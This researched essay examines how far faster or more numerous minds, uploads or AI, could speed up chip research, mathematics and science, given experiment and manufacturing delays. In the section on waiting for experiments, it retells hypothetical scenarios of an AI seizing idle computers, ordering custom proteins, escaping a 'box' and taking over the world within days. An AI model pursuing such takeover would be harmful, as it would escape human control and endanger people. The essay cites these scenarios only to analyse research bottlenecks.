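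On the historical trend, twenty doublings take 40 years. The uploads think a thousand times faster, but their 78 days are only about 185 times quicker than that. The remaining factor of 5.4 comes from hiring. Call the work that today's researchers do in a year one team-year. With λ = 1, twenty doublings take 214 team-years regardless of how the work is scheduled. The real industry enlarges its team by 7 percent a year until it is 16 times its original size, so over the 40 years it averages 5.4 teams. The uploads do all 214 team-years with a single team, which can't grow in the ordinary way in 78 days.

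To gain the full factor of a thousand, the uploads would have to increase their numbers by 7 percent per subjective year. Their numbers would double about every three and a half calendar days, and they would finish after two weeks. People can't train engineers at that rate, but uploads could be copied that fast if there were enough computers to run them.

The answer also depends on which spending counts as chip research. Intel, for example, filed 75 percent of its patents in semiconductors in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. Much of its later research may have had little to do with transistor counts, so Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. The last two columns apply the formula to some of them.

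| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β | 20 doublings at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.14 | 43 days |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.2 | 78 days |
| Broad definition, conglomerates counted at half weight | 26-fold | 0.22 | 93 days |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 1.6 years |

Intel alone is a poor guide because in 1971 it was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research, and most of its later growth came from gaining a larger share of the industry. The other definitions give between six weeks and three months.

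A field with a high β would gain much less. If β is 3.4 and growth is 1.5 percent a year, doubling the productivity of the American economy takes almost 190 years at constant effort, nearly as long as twenty doublings of chips. A thousandfold speed-up would shorten that first doubling to about ten weeks, but the second would take two years and the third more than twenty.

Transistor counts may also be unable to double twenty more times. The largest processors now have around 200 billion transistors, and a million times as many would outnumber the atoms on the chip's surface. Designers could stack transistors in layers or find other ways to compute, but the growth law extrapolates the past trend without accounting for physical limits.

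### Faster researchers or more of them

If λ = 1, making a field's researchers a thousand times faster has the same effect as having a thousand times as many at ordinary speed. If λ is below 1, the speed-up helps much more, because λ discounts only work done in parallel.

Economists don't agree on the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues used 1, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for the declining talent of extra recruits, and tried 3/4 as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how quickly technology might advance once AI does the research, also uses 3/4, for the economy as a whole, but warns that λ is hard to tell apart from β. In chips, for example, effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same. Ideas could have become harder to find, the extra researchers could have duplicated each other's work, or both. The data fix only the ratio of λ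 to β, which is 5, so a lower λ requires a lower β.

| λ | β | 20 doublings at constant effort | With 1,000 times more researchers | With researchers 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 214 years | 78 days | 78 days |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 133 years | 9 months | 49 days |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 86 years | 2.7 years | 31 days |

At λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress only 32-fold, so they need 2.7 years to do what researchers working a thousand times faster do in a month. The last column falls as duplication gets worse because, if much of the extra effort since 1971 was duplicated work, the problems themselves can't have become so much harder. A team of constant size benefits from the easier problems without any added duplication.

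The 2.7-year figure may be too optimistic. Bloom and colleagues point out that λ could be lower in the short run than in the long run, because a field that suddenly doubles its researchers wastes more of their work than one that grows slowly. The industry took 43 years to expand 18-fold, and nobody has seen an industry expand a thousandfold at once.

Speeding up researchers avoids the duplication penalty of adding more of them, because each step in research depends on earlier results. A thousand engineers who start on the same morning will pursue many ideas that a colleague's result would have ruled out, while one fast engineer would already know that result. A team of sped-up uploads would still duplicate the same amount of work per subjective year as it did at ordinary speed.

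Yudkowsky offers Intel's hiring as evidence that chip research has this structure. Intel could have doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, though this would have been expensive, since research already cost about 17 percent of sales. Intel didn't do it, and Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it hadn't yet made. If all the worthwhile ideas had been available at once, twice as many people would have found them in half the time, and Intel could then have cut its research budget.

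Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested another explanation, that Intel might have been waiting for discoveries made outside the company. Intel might also have judged that customers wouldn't buy new processors twice as often. The industry as a whole did hire many more researchers over time, so its choice not to hire faster at any one moment shows only that faster hiring didn't seem worthwhile then.

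Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's chess game against the World Team. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone. Kasparov still won, after 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

By Yudkowsky's count, the voters had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov. He attributes their defeat to how little of their thinking people can pass on to each other. A player who understood one aspect of a position could only describe it in words, and couldn't copy that understanding into a hundred others, have each of them examine a variation, and then combine their findings in one mind. He concedes that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum, while the team couldn't follow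 his reasoning.

Even without the forum, the game would be only a loose comparison. Most of the five thousand voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, so the game pitted numbers against skill, and both sides had equal time. A closer test would be whether one member of the team, given a thousand times as long to think, could beat a thousand equally strong players who voted on their moves.

Yudkowsky suspects that extra researchers add so little in large part for social reasons. He has noticed that a start-up with ten people often seems as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand, and he wonders whether any organisation has room for only a few people who feel their work counts. He admits that this sociology is not really his field. If he is right, well-organised uploads might suffer less from large numbers than people do, and the difference between the last two columns of the table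 would shrink.

### Trammell's ceiling

Under the growth law, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. The law has this flaw for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, for example, a million times more researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and a trillion times more make it a million times faster.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls this implausible. He imagines a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's output in ten minutes with today's tools. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes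 at once, but without one, adding people can't remove the waiting.

He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning everything that helps people divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. A field can only use as much research effort as its parallelization technology can absorb, and any researchers beyond that limit contribute nothing. Suppose the chip industry's present technology of this kind could absorb ten times its present effort. With λ = 0.5, a thousand times more researchers would at first make progress 3.2 times faster, instead of 32 times. Improving the technology would raise the limit, but that also takes research.

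*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a milder version of the idea. A growing population of researchers would presumably start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. The remaining tasks would be increasingly hard to divide, so λ would fall as the population rose.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. That would explain why the standard law fits the past well enough, and why it could still fail after a sudden thousandfold increase. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said that the law could predict either too much progress or too little. Human brains exchange information slowly, and if this has limited research all along, minds that could be enlarged or closely linked might remove a constraint that is built into the historical figures.

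His criticism applies mainly to adding researchers. A team running at s = 1,000 has no more colleagues to coordinate than before, and it can hold as many meetings per subjective year. But fast engineers would still face delays in the robot factory, because testing a change on a production line takes just as long however fast they think. Trammell makes a similar distinction for computer experiments. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens an experiment whose steps must happen in sequence. Uploads that ran their simulations on equally fast hardware might not notice any delay until they needed a physical test.

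### Chips that speed up their designers

So far the speed factor has been fixed. If the uploads run on the chips they design, s rises along with A, as in Yudkowsky's self-accelerating equation. That equation left out rising difficulty. With difficulty included, and s starting at 1 and rising in proportion to A, the growth law becomes

dA/dt = g₀ · A^(2−β)

For any β below 1, A goes to infinity at a finite time:

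t = 1 / ((1 − β) · g₀)

With a two-year doubling time, the explosion happens after 34 months if β = 0 and after 43 months if β = 0.2. So the difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured delays the explosion by about nine months but does not prevent it.

The first doubling takes 18 months, and each later one takes 57 percent as long as the last, compared with 50 percent if β were 0. Each doubling is harder for the uploads than the one before. They spend 214 subjective years on twenty doublings, the same number a constant team would need at ordinary speed, but nearly all of those years fall within the last few calendar months before the explosion. At β = 1 there would be no explosion, and the uploads would continue at one doubling every two years, as Kurzweil had suggested.

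The uploads could instead use better chips to run more copies of themselves at ordinary speed. The exponent in the equation is then 1 + λ − β, and an explosion occurs whenever λ exceeds β. This condition holds too, because the chip data put λ at five times β, whatever the actual value of λ. At λ = 0.5, the solution reaches infinity after about seven years with extra copies, compared with a little over three years with faster uploads.

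With extra copies, Trammell's ceiling matters again. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate may rise once without accelerating further. We can't tell which of these would happen from past growth in chips and research effort, because the industry has never hit such a ceiling in a way that would reveal how fast it rises.

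Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a more general condition for explosive growth in an economy where several fields of research improve one another. For example, better chips help software research, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these effects combined outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A field with a high β could therefore still take part in an explosion if other fields helped it enough. In one simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce an explosion within six years.

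These dates are not forecasts. If the uploads in the equation for faster minds began at s = 1,000 and their speed then rose with their chips, that speed would become infinite in 31 hours, but a factory needs months to turn one finished design into chips.

### Equipment, wafers and experiments

The problem is that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing all research spending by a wage, but firms also spend that money on machines, materials and test wafers, the discs of silicon on which engineers try out a new process. The resulting "effective number of researchers" is the number of scientists that firms could have hired if they had bought nothing else. A discussion published by the OECD stresses that it is not a headcount.

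Bloom and colleagues reasonably count equipment as part of research effort, because they want to know what a given amount of progress costs. When effort in their data rises 18-fold, researchers get more instruments and wafers along with more colleagues. A thousandfold speed-up of the researchers alone would add no equipment. To do 214 team-years of work in 78 days in the usual way, the uploads would need 214 years' worth of test wafers, and either a thousand copies of every machine in the laboratory or machines that ran a thousand times faster. Extra copies wouldn't help where one test has to finish before the next can start.

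Amdahl's law shows roughly how much the work other than thinking limits the speed-up. The thinking share of chip research, p, can't be estimated from total spending, so the table uses several values. It assumes λ = 1 and s = 1,000, and covers both a team of constant size and one that grows by the historical 7 percent per calendar year.

| Thinking share p | 20 doublings, constant team | 20 doublings, growing team |
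|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 days | 78 days |
| 0.99 | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | 22 years | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 107 years | 31 years |
| Ordinary researchers | 214 years | 40 years |

If the industry keeps growing as it did, researchers who think a thousand times faster (s = 1,000) save 27 of the 40 years when thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time (p = 0.9), and nine years when it takes up half (p = 0.5). If their team stays the same size, thinking has to take up about 82 percent of a project's time for them just to match ordinary engineers whose industry keeps hiring.

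## Million-fold minds that must wait for experiments

These estimates depend on how much of research is thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suspects that thinking is "maybe even a small part". His 2008 blog post *Thinkism* takes its title from his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. The post is about AI that is smarter than people, but most of it applies to uploads as well.

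Kelly was attacking a scenario in which a newly built AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and, a few hours later, works out how to design proteins that fold into any shape it needs. The AI emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make short proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines.

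Kelly expects that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the answer. Studying the records of past nuclear experiments wouldn't give anyone a working fusion reactor a day later. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

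Existing data usually fit several explanations, and no amount of thinking will show which one is right. Somebody has to run an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, and if it involves living cells, it takes as long as the cells take to grow. Simulations can run faster, but researchers can check a simulation only by comparing it with real cells, which grow at their usual pace.

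Kelly expects AI to speed up science and help it a great deal, including by asking questions that no human would ask. But he objects to the idea of instant discovery, and thinks a goal like ending ageing would still take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

### Waiting in subjective time

At high speed factors, ordinary delays become extremely long for the people who wait through them.

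| Delay | Calendar time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 | Subjective time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short computer test | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A gut bacterium dividing | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| A rush order from a laboratory | 72 hours | 8.2 years | 8,200 years |
| A mouse growing old | about 2.5 years | 2,500 years | 2.5 million years |
| Building the Large Hadron Collider | about 10 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years |

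A forty-year career at s = 1,000 lasts about fifteen calendar days, long enough for almost five consecutive rush orders. At s = 1,000,000 it lasts 21 minutes, and about two hundred careers would fit between placing an order and receiving it. The computer could pause the uploads or run them slowly to spare them the wait, but the project would finish no sooner.

Suppose a project needs R experiments in a row, each lasting a time d, and a total of H years of thought, and nobody thinks while an experiment runs. Its calendar time is

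T = R · d + H/s

A project with a hundred three-day experiments, run one after another with two weeks of thought before each, takes ordinary researchers 1,700 days, or 4.7 years. At s = 1,000, the thinking takes less than a day and a half, but the experiments still take 300 days, so the project runs only 5.6 times faster. A further thousandfold increase in speed saves little more than a day. To go faster, the uploads have to run fewer experiments in a row or shorten each one.

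### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky argues that waiting for people delays most research far more than waiting for instruments does. He points out that most laboratories shut down overnight so their researchers can sleep. If instruments were the limit, nobody would leave them idle. At observatories and particle accelerators, every minute is scheduled.

When the test came up in an online discussion, several readers answered that their laboratories do run all night. One described researchers taking shifts to watch the equipment. Another, while writing a thesis, had started a program each afternoon and collected the results the next morning. A third had spent three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data around the clock. Even if the design and building had consisted entirely of thinking, infinitely fast thinking would only have cut the project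 from about fifteen months to about twelve.

A defender of the test replied that people who watch equipment are technicians, not proper researchers. The reader with the year of data answered that by this standard a young scientist might be 10 percent researcher, 60 percent technician and 30 percent salesperson, because of the time spent seeking funding. Whatever the job is called, an upload would still have to wait a year for a year of data.

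The test measures spare capacity. A laboratory that works eight hours a day could do at most three times as much with the same instruments if its researchers never slept. A microscope that is busy for one hour a day could do 24 times as much. Those gains are large, but a thousandfold speed-up would exhaust the spare capacity almost at once. Some laboratories may also be in use when nobody is there, because cell cultures keep growing overnight.

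### Building faster instruments

Yudkowsky argues that investors would fund faster equipment once it became the bottleneck, and a simple example illustrates why. In a project with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments, instruments that ran twice as fast would today cut the total from 100 days to 95, making the project about 5 percent faster. If the researchers ran at s = 1,000, the same instruments would cut the total from 10.1 days to 5.1, nearly doubling the project's speed.

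Building the instruments would still take time. Yudkowsky compares this to the delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which atoms release seconds after they split. These neutrons are a small fraction of the total, but they slow the chain reaction enough for operators to control it.

The delay depends on whether better instruments also help build the next ones. Suppose each generation of instruments is twice as fast as the last and the first takes two years to build. The uploads need ten generations for a thousandfold speedup. That takes twenty years if every generation takes two, but just under four if each takes half as long as the one before.

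The Second World War shows how money and urgency can speed up innovation. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists the radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers of those six years, and guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. The guess is generous, because engineers were already working on radar and jet engines in the 1930s. Much of the acceleration also came from construction. About nine tenths of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories and the production of material for the first atomic bombs. That supports Yudkowsky's point about redirected investment, but the factories still took years to build and start up.

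### Getting more out of old data

Researchers may also need fewer new experiments than Kelly assumes. According to *Think Twice*, people often have everything they need for a discovery but fail to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made something as complex.

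These cases suit uploads fairly well, because someone who could think about a problem for two thousand years might have found an idea that everyone else missed in that time. But they are successes picked with hindsight, and nobody knows how many such ideas are left.

*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It takes this to suggest that a mind with the right methods could reach scientific conclusions from very little data. But the participants had seen Napoleon's face many times, so they only needed enough information to pick it out from the faces they already knew. A scientist studying an unknown mechanism has no such memory to search.

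Yudkowsky thinks people make very poor use of the evidence they already have, though he notes that learners can progress much faster by choosing their own questions. Say a drug becomes toxic at one of a thousand possible doses. A researcher who picks each test after seeing the last result can find that dose in ten tests, because each one halves the range. Someone who has only old results can be sure of it only if an earlier researcher happened to test the doses on either side of the threshold.

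The protein step in Kelly's scenario has since become a partial test of this dispute. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if computation alone could predict the shapes of proteins, molecular nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision) would probably follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins. The old data did hold more than people had extracted, but AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, though this counts only weakly against Yudkowsky, who had in mind a superintelligence that used the predictions.

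### Fewer and shorter rounds

When new experiments are unavoidable, *Think Twice* suggests running them in parallel, making them smaller and choosing them better. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

With such a machine, the researcher looking for a toxic dose could test all thousand doses at once instead of running ten tests in a row. If a test takes three days, the answer would arrive in three days instead of thirty. This is probably the best reply to Kelly, because it saves time without speeding up the cells' metabolism. But each further round the researchers skip doubles the number of tests, so replacing twenty rounds with one takes about a million tests. They also have to know all the candidates in advance, which they often don't when one discovery suggests the next.

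Smaller experiments are often faster too. *Think Twice* proposes that, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall from the tower takes about 3.4 seconds, and a fall of a tenth of a millimetre takes about 4.5 milliseconds. The distance is 560,000 times shorter, but the fall is only about 750 times faster because fall time shrinks with the square root of the distance. Ageing research has no obvious equivalent, since even mice, which already serve as small stand-ins for humans, take years to grow old.

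With enough computing power, uploads could run simulated experiments at the speed they think. A reader of Kelly's republished essay observed that when scientists can put much of reality into a computer model, experimenting on the model is a form of thinking. *Think Twice* predicts that fast minds will check each part of a model against reality once and then reuse it at any speed, as engineers do when they calculate the forces in a bridge. That works where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power for the calculation, but it works much less well for a living cell, where they are still discovering what the model has to include.

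### A civilisation in a box

Yudkowsky suggests imagining a fast mind as a whole civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a lonely spirit trapped in a statue. The civilisation's members would study all incoming data as carefully as codebreakers study an intercepted message. They would also plan each action in the outside world to gain faster ways of acting as soon as possible.

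He concedes that they would spend much of their subjective time waiting. In a footnote, he imagines an AI that took over the world in four days but protests that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-made proteins. (To fit that wait into four days, the AI would have to run at nearly two million times human speed.) He argues that the waiting might not take long in outside time.

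Kelly and Yudkowsky agree that fast minds would have to wait for experiments, but disagree about how many times. If developing tools for building at the molecular scale takes five rush orders, the civilisation in the box has them in about two weeks. A treatment for ageing that needs ten successive trials on mice that live two and a half years would take 25 years. Neither estimates how many rounds of experiments any real technology would need, and the number surely differs a great deal between fields.

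### Which fields wait for what

Most of science and engineering falls between Yudkowsky's two extremes, mathematics at one end and astronomy and high-energy physics at the other. The table below starts with the fields whose progress is most limited by thinking.

| Field | What researchers wait for | What would shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | very little, occasionally a long calculation | faster computers |
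| Algorithm design | test runs on computers | faster computers, or more of them |
| Chip design | simulations, then the first real chips | faster computers, until manufacture begins |
| Drug screening | cells and chemical reactions | robots that run many tests at once |
| Chip manufacture | test wafers on their way through the factory | faster machines |
| Ageing research | animals growing old | early signs that predict lifespan |
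| Astronomy and high-energy physics | the construction of instruments, then time on them | more instruments |

Algorithm design belongs near mathematics in the table because its experiments are computations. A programmer can often prove on paper that a new sorting method works and then test it in under a second. Even these tests would feel slow at s = 1,000,000, because a processor core that ticks three billion times a second would tick only 3,000 times per subjective second. For comparison, ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945, could do 5,000 additions a second. Algorithms for training AI belong further down the table, because testing one can use thousands of processors for weeks.

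Chip manufacture belongs near the other end. Its experiments are physical, and a wafer has to go through most steps in a fixed order, so a second factory doesn't make the first wafer finish sooner. Chip factories also run day and night, which by Yudkowsky's test means that their machines are the limit. Chip designers mostly go home in the evening, though many leave simulations running.

How much a field would gain from faster minds can change. Drug screening would gain more now that robots do the pipetting people used to do by hand, and any field would gain more if its researchers found a reliable simulation. Astronomers could shorten the queue for telescopes by building more of them, but they would still have to wait for a distant planet to orbit its star.

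### Mathematics in 2026

If thought is almost the only limit in mathematics, much faster thinking should speed up mathematics by nearly the same factor. Nobody can test this with uploads, but AI systems produced several very large proofs in the second half of 2026, and we know how long they took. All of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step.

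The first was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and people expected translating it into Lean to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of the company's AI model Claude translated it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, while a researcher occasionally suggested what to work on next.

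The AI agents worked faster than they expected, judging by their own planning. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, their shared plan on the morning of the fifth day still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. They completed the entire proof six days later, although they had estimated that another step would take months.

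Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had £1 million and five years for a project to put a more modern proof into Lean. Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days, but the two efforts had different aims. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard explains that he had promised to formalise less of the proof, but also to add to Lean's shared library and write a guide to help people explore the argument. He adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about mathematics from the AI proof, since almost nobody doubted the theorem.

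Two months later, Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work went beyond transcription, turning up 34 notable discrepancies in the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they took a different route around a problem in one published argument.

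The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test because nobody had a proof to translate. It concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, and it had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that finding it took months of repeated work under expert guidance. Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

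These results fit the sorting of fields well. No step in any of the three proofs had to wait for a delivery, a living thing or a new instrument. The agents could use Lean to check on a computer whether a step was valid. Outsiders could also check the result quickly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release.

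They don't measure what speed alone would achieve, because the AI agents differed from human mathematicians in number and knowledge as well as speed. In the Fermat project, the agents produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly what 1,900 people would produce by talking without a break for 11 days. That total doesn't show how fast each agent worked. Having many agents wasn't enough by itself either. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating, and they succeeded only after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

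Once proving was fast, other delays began to matter. Xena reports that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Lean's whole mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. At s = 1,000,000, an hour of compiling would last 114 subjective years. For everyone else, the slowest step is understanding the result. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas behind Alpöge's proof, because they move only at "biological speeds".

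Researchers disagree about how far this success extends beyond mathematics. Williams thinks the ability to prove such theorems may not carry over much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky, who is more worried, says the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

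The pace of research, though, depends on how long a test takes as well as how definite its result is. A reader of Aaronson's post asked for cures for a few diseases next, and perhaps a workable fusion reactor, nearly the same examples Kelly chose in 2008. Both have definite tests, since doctors can see whether patients recover and engineers can measure whether a reactor produces more energy than it uses. But patients need time to respond to treatment, and engineers have to build the reactor before they can test it.

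## One generation of chips, from design to volume production

Developing a new generation of chips involves almost every kind of research work. Engineers think, run simulations, wait for factory machines and test the results. If we estimate how long each stage takes and how much of it is thinking, we can calculate how much sooner sped-up engineers would finish.

A generation consists of a process, which is the recipe for turning silicon wafers into chips, and the designs that use it. Each design specifies the circuits of one chip, and many designs share a process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report.

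A better chip may therefore need only a new design for an existing process, or it may need a new process too, which an existing plant can sometimes run after a refit. In the slowest case, it also needs a new plant full of new machines.

### Developing a process

TSMC began volume production with its 3-nanometre process in 2022 and with its 2-nanometre process in the fourth quarter of 2025 (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026). The names no longer match any length on the chip. The two processes entered production only three years apart, though each takes much longer to develop, because TSMC works on several at once. While the 2-nanometre process entered production, the company was also developing the next two, A16 and A14, and exploring what might follow. It was studying some materials for use in ten years or more.

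Process engineers make test wafers, measure the transistors, change a material or a temperature and try again. Some experiments need only a few of the manufacturing steps. But a step that works well alone can damage what earlier steps built, so engineers also have to run wafers through the whole process, which takes weeks or months.

### Designing a chip

Chip designers describe in code what each part of the chip should do. Software turns the code into circuits and arranges them on the chip, while engineers run simulations to look for errors. When they are satisfied, they send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

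Nearly all of that is thinking and computing. Engineers check a design so thoroughly because they can't correct a mistake in the circuits once the chip exists. To fix one, they have to change the layout, make new masks and start again with fresh wafers.

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Writing an advanced mask takes roughly half a day of machine time. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, puts the number of mask layers at 40 to 50 for a 28-nanometre chip, 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres and perhaps 100 at 5 nanometres. The manufacturer can start processing wafers once the first few masks are ready.

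### A wafer's trip through the plant

To make each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern onto it, etch away material and deposit more. Including cleaning and inspection, an advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps.

The industry measures a plant's speed in days per mask layer. Chip companies used to publish joint targets for this figure, and the targets below come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2007). A lot is a batch of wafers, usually 25, that travels through the plant together.

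| Priority | Days per layer, 2007 | Days per layer, target for 2022 | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lots | 1.5 | 1.05 | 105 to 150 days |
| Hot lots, the most urgent 5 percent | 0.55 | 0.39 | 39 to 55 days |
| Super-hot lots, the most urgent 1 percent | 0.32 | 0.30 | 30 to 32 days |

The later targets assumed larger wafers, which the industry still hasn't adopted, but the range for ordinary lots is realistic. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives the actual average as 1 to 1.5 days per layer. In the article, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, says that "it takes much longer to make chips" even though plants are better run than they used to be, because the complexity of chips has grown faster than the productivity of the machines.

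In the roadmap, an ordinary lot's total time is 3.1 times its time on machines, so it spends about two thirds of its time waiting. For a hot lot, the ratio is only 1.3.

Ordinary lots wait because plants keep their machines busy. Equipment accounts for more than three quarters of a plant's capital cost, and in the roadmap the machines that limit output, usually those for lithography (projecting the patterns), work 92 to 94 percent of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, a new job waits on average u/(1 − u) times as long as the machine takes to do one job. The wait is therefore almost sixteen times the length of a job at 94 percent, compared with one at 50 percent. Most machines in a plant are less busy than the lithography machines, and schedulers coordinate jobs better than chance would, so the overall wait is shorter than the 94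 percent figure implies.

Faster thinking would not shorten packaging or testing. In packaging, machines cut finished wafers into chips, mount the chips and connect them to memory and power. Testing follows, and in one standard reliability test, chips run hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

### Raising the yield

The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model it is

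yield = e^(−area × D)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. An AI chip can be as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about eight square centimetres. With half a defect per square centimetre, fewer than 2 percent of such chips work. With a tenth of a defect, 45 percent do.

Engineers raise the yield by tracing defects to the steps that cause them, correcting those steps and running more wafers. Diagnosing a defect takes hard thought, but engineers can't tell whether they were right until the next wafers are finished. According to TechNode, TSMC said its 2-nanometre process was improving faster than its 3-nanometre process had, even though the 2-nanometre transistors have a more complicated structure.

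### Plants and lithography machines

Building a chip plant takes about two years almost anywhere. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 690 in Europe and the Middle East, 701 in China, 736 in the Americas and 781 in Southeast Asia. These figures exclude the time spent on planning and permits.

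In the United States, the average time to build a chip plant rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. More recently, TrendForce reported that TSMC's Arizona plant was running a year behind its original target.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) printing machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine ships in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Chipmakers usually order them at least a year ahead. If delivery takes eighteen months, a company that orders one when it breaks ground in Taiwan will get it about fifteen weeks before an average plant there starts production. The 2007 roadmap allowed thirteen weeks between moving in the first machine and finishing the first complete wafer, so a delay of more than about two weeks would hold up the whole plant.

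A new type of chipmaking machine takes far longer to develop. ASML delivered its first EUV lithography prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume production until 2019.

### Totals at different speeds

Adding these stages up takes some guesswork, because companies don't publish how much of each stage's time goes to thinking. The estimates below assume a chip with 100 mask layers, at 1.25 days per layer for ordinary lots and half a day per layer for the hot lots used in process research. A prototype then takes 170 days: 15 to make the first masks, 125 to process the wafers, and 30 for packaging and testing.

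| Stage | Thinking, days | Everything else, days |
|---|---|---|
| **New design, existing process** | | |
| Circuit design and verification | 510 | 30 (computer runs) |
| Prototype | 0 | 170 |
| Debugging and correction | 90 | 30 (laboratory tests) |
| Corrected version | 0 | 170 |
| First production lots | 0 | 155 |
| **New process, existing plant** | | |
| Process research | 825 | 1,000 (20 rounds of test wafers) |
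| Refitting the plant | 0 | 70 |
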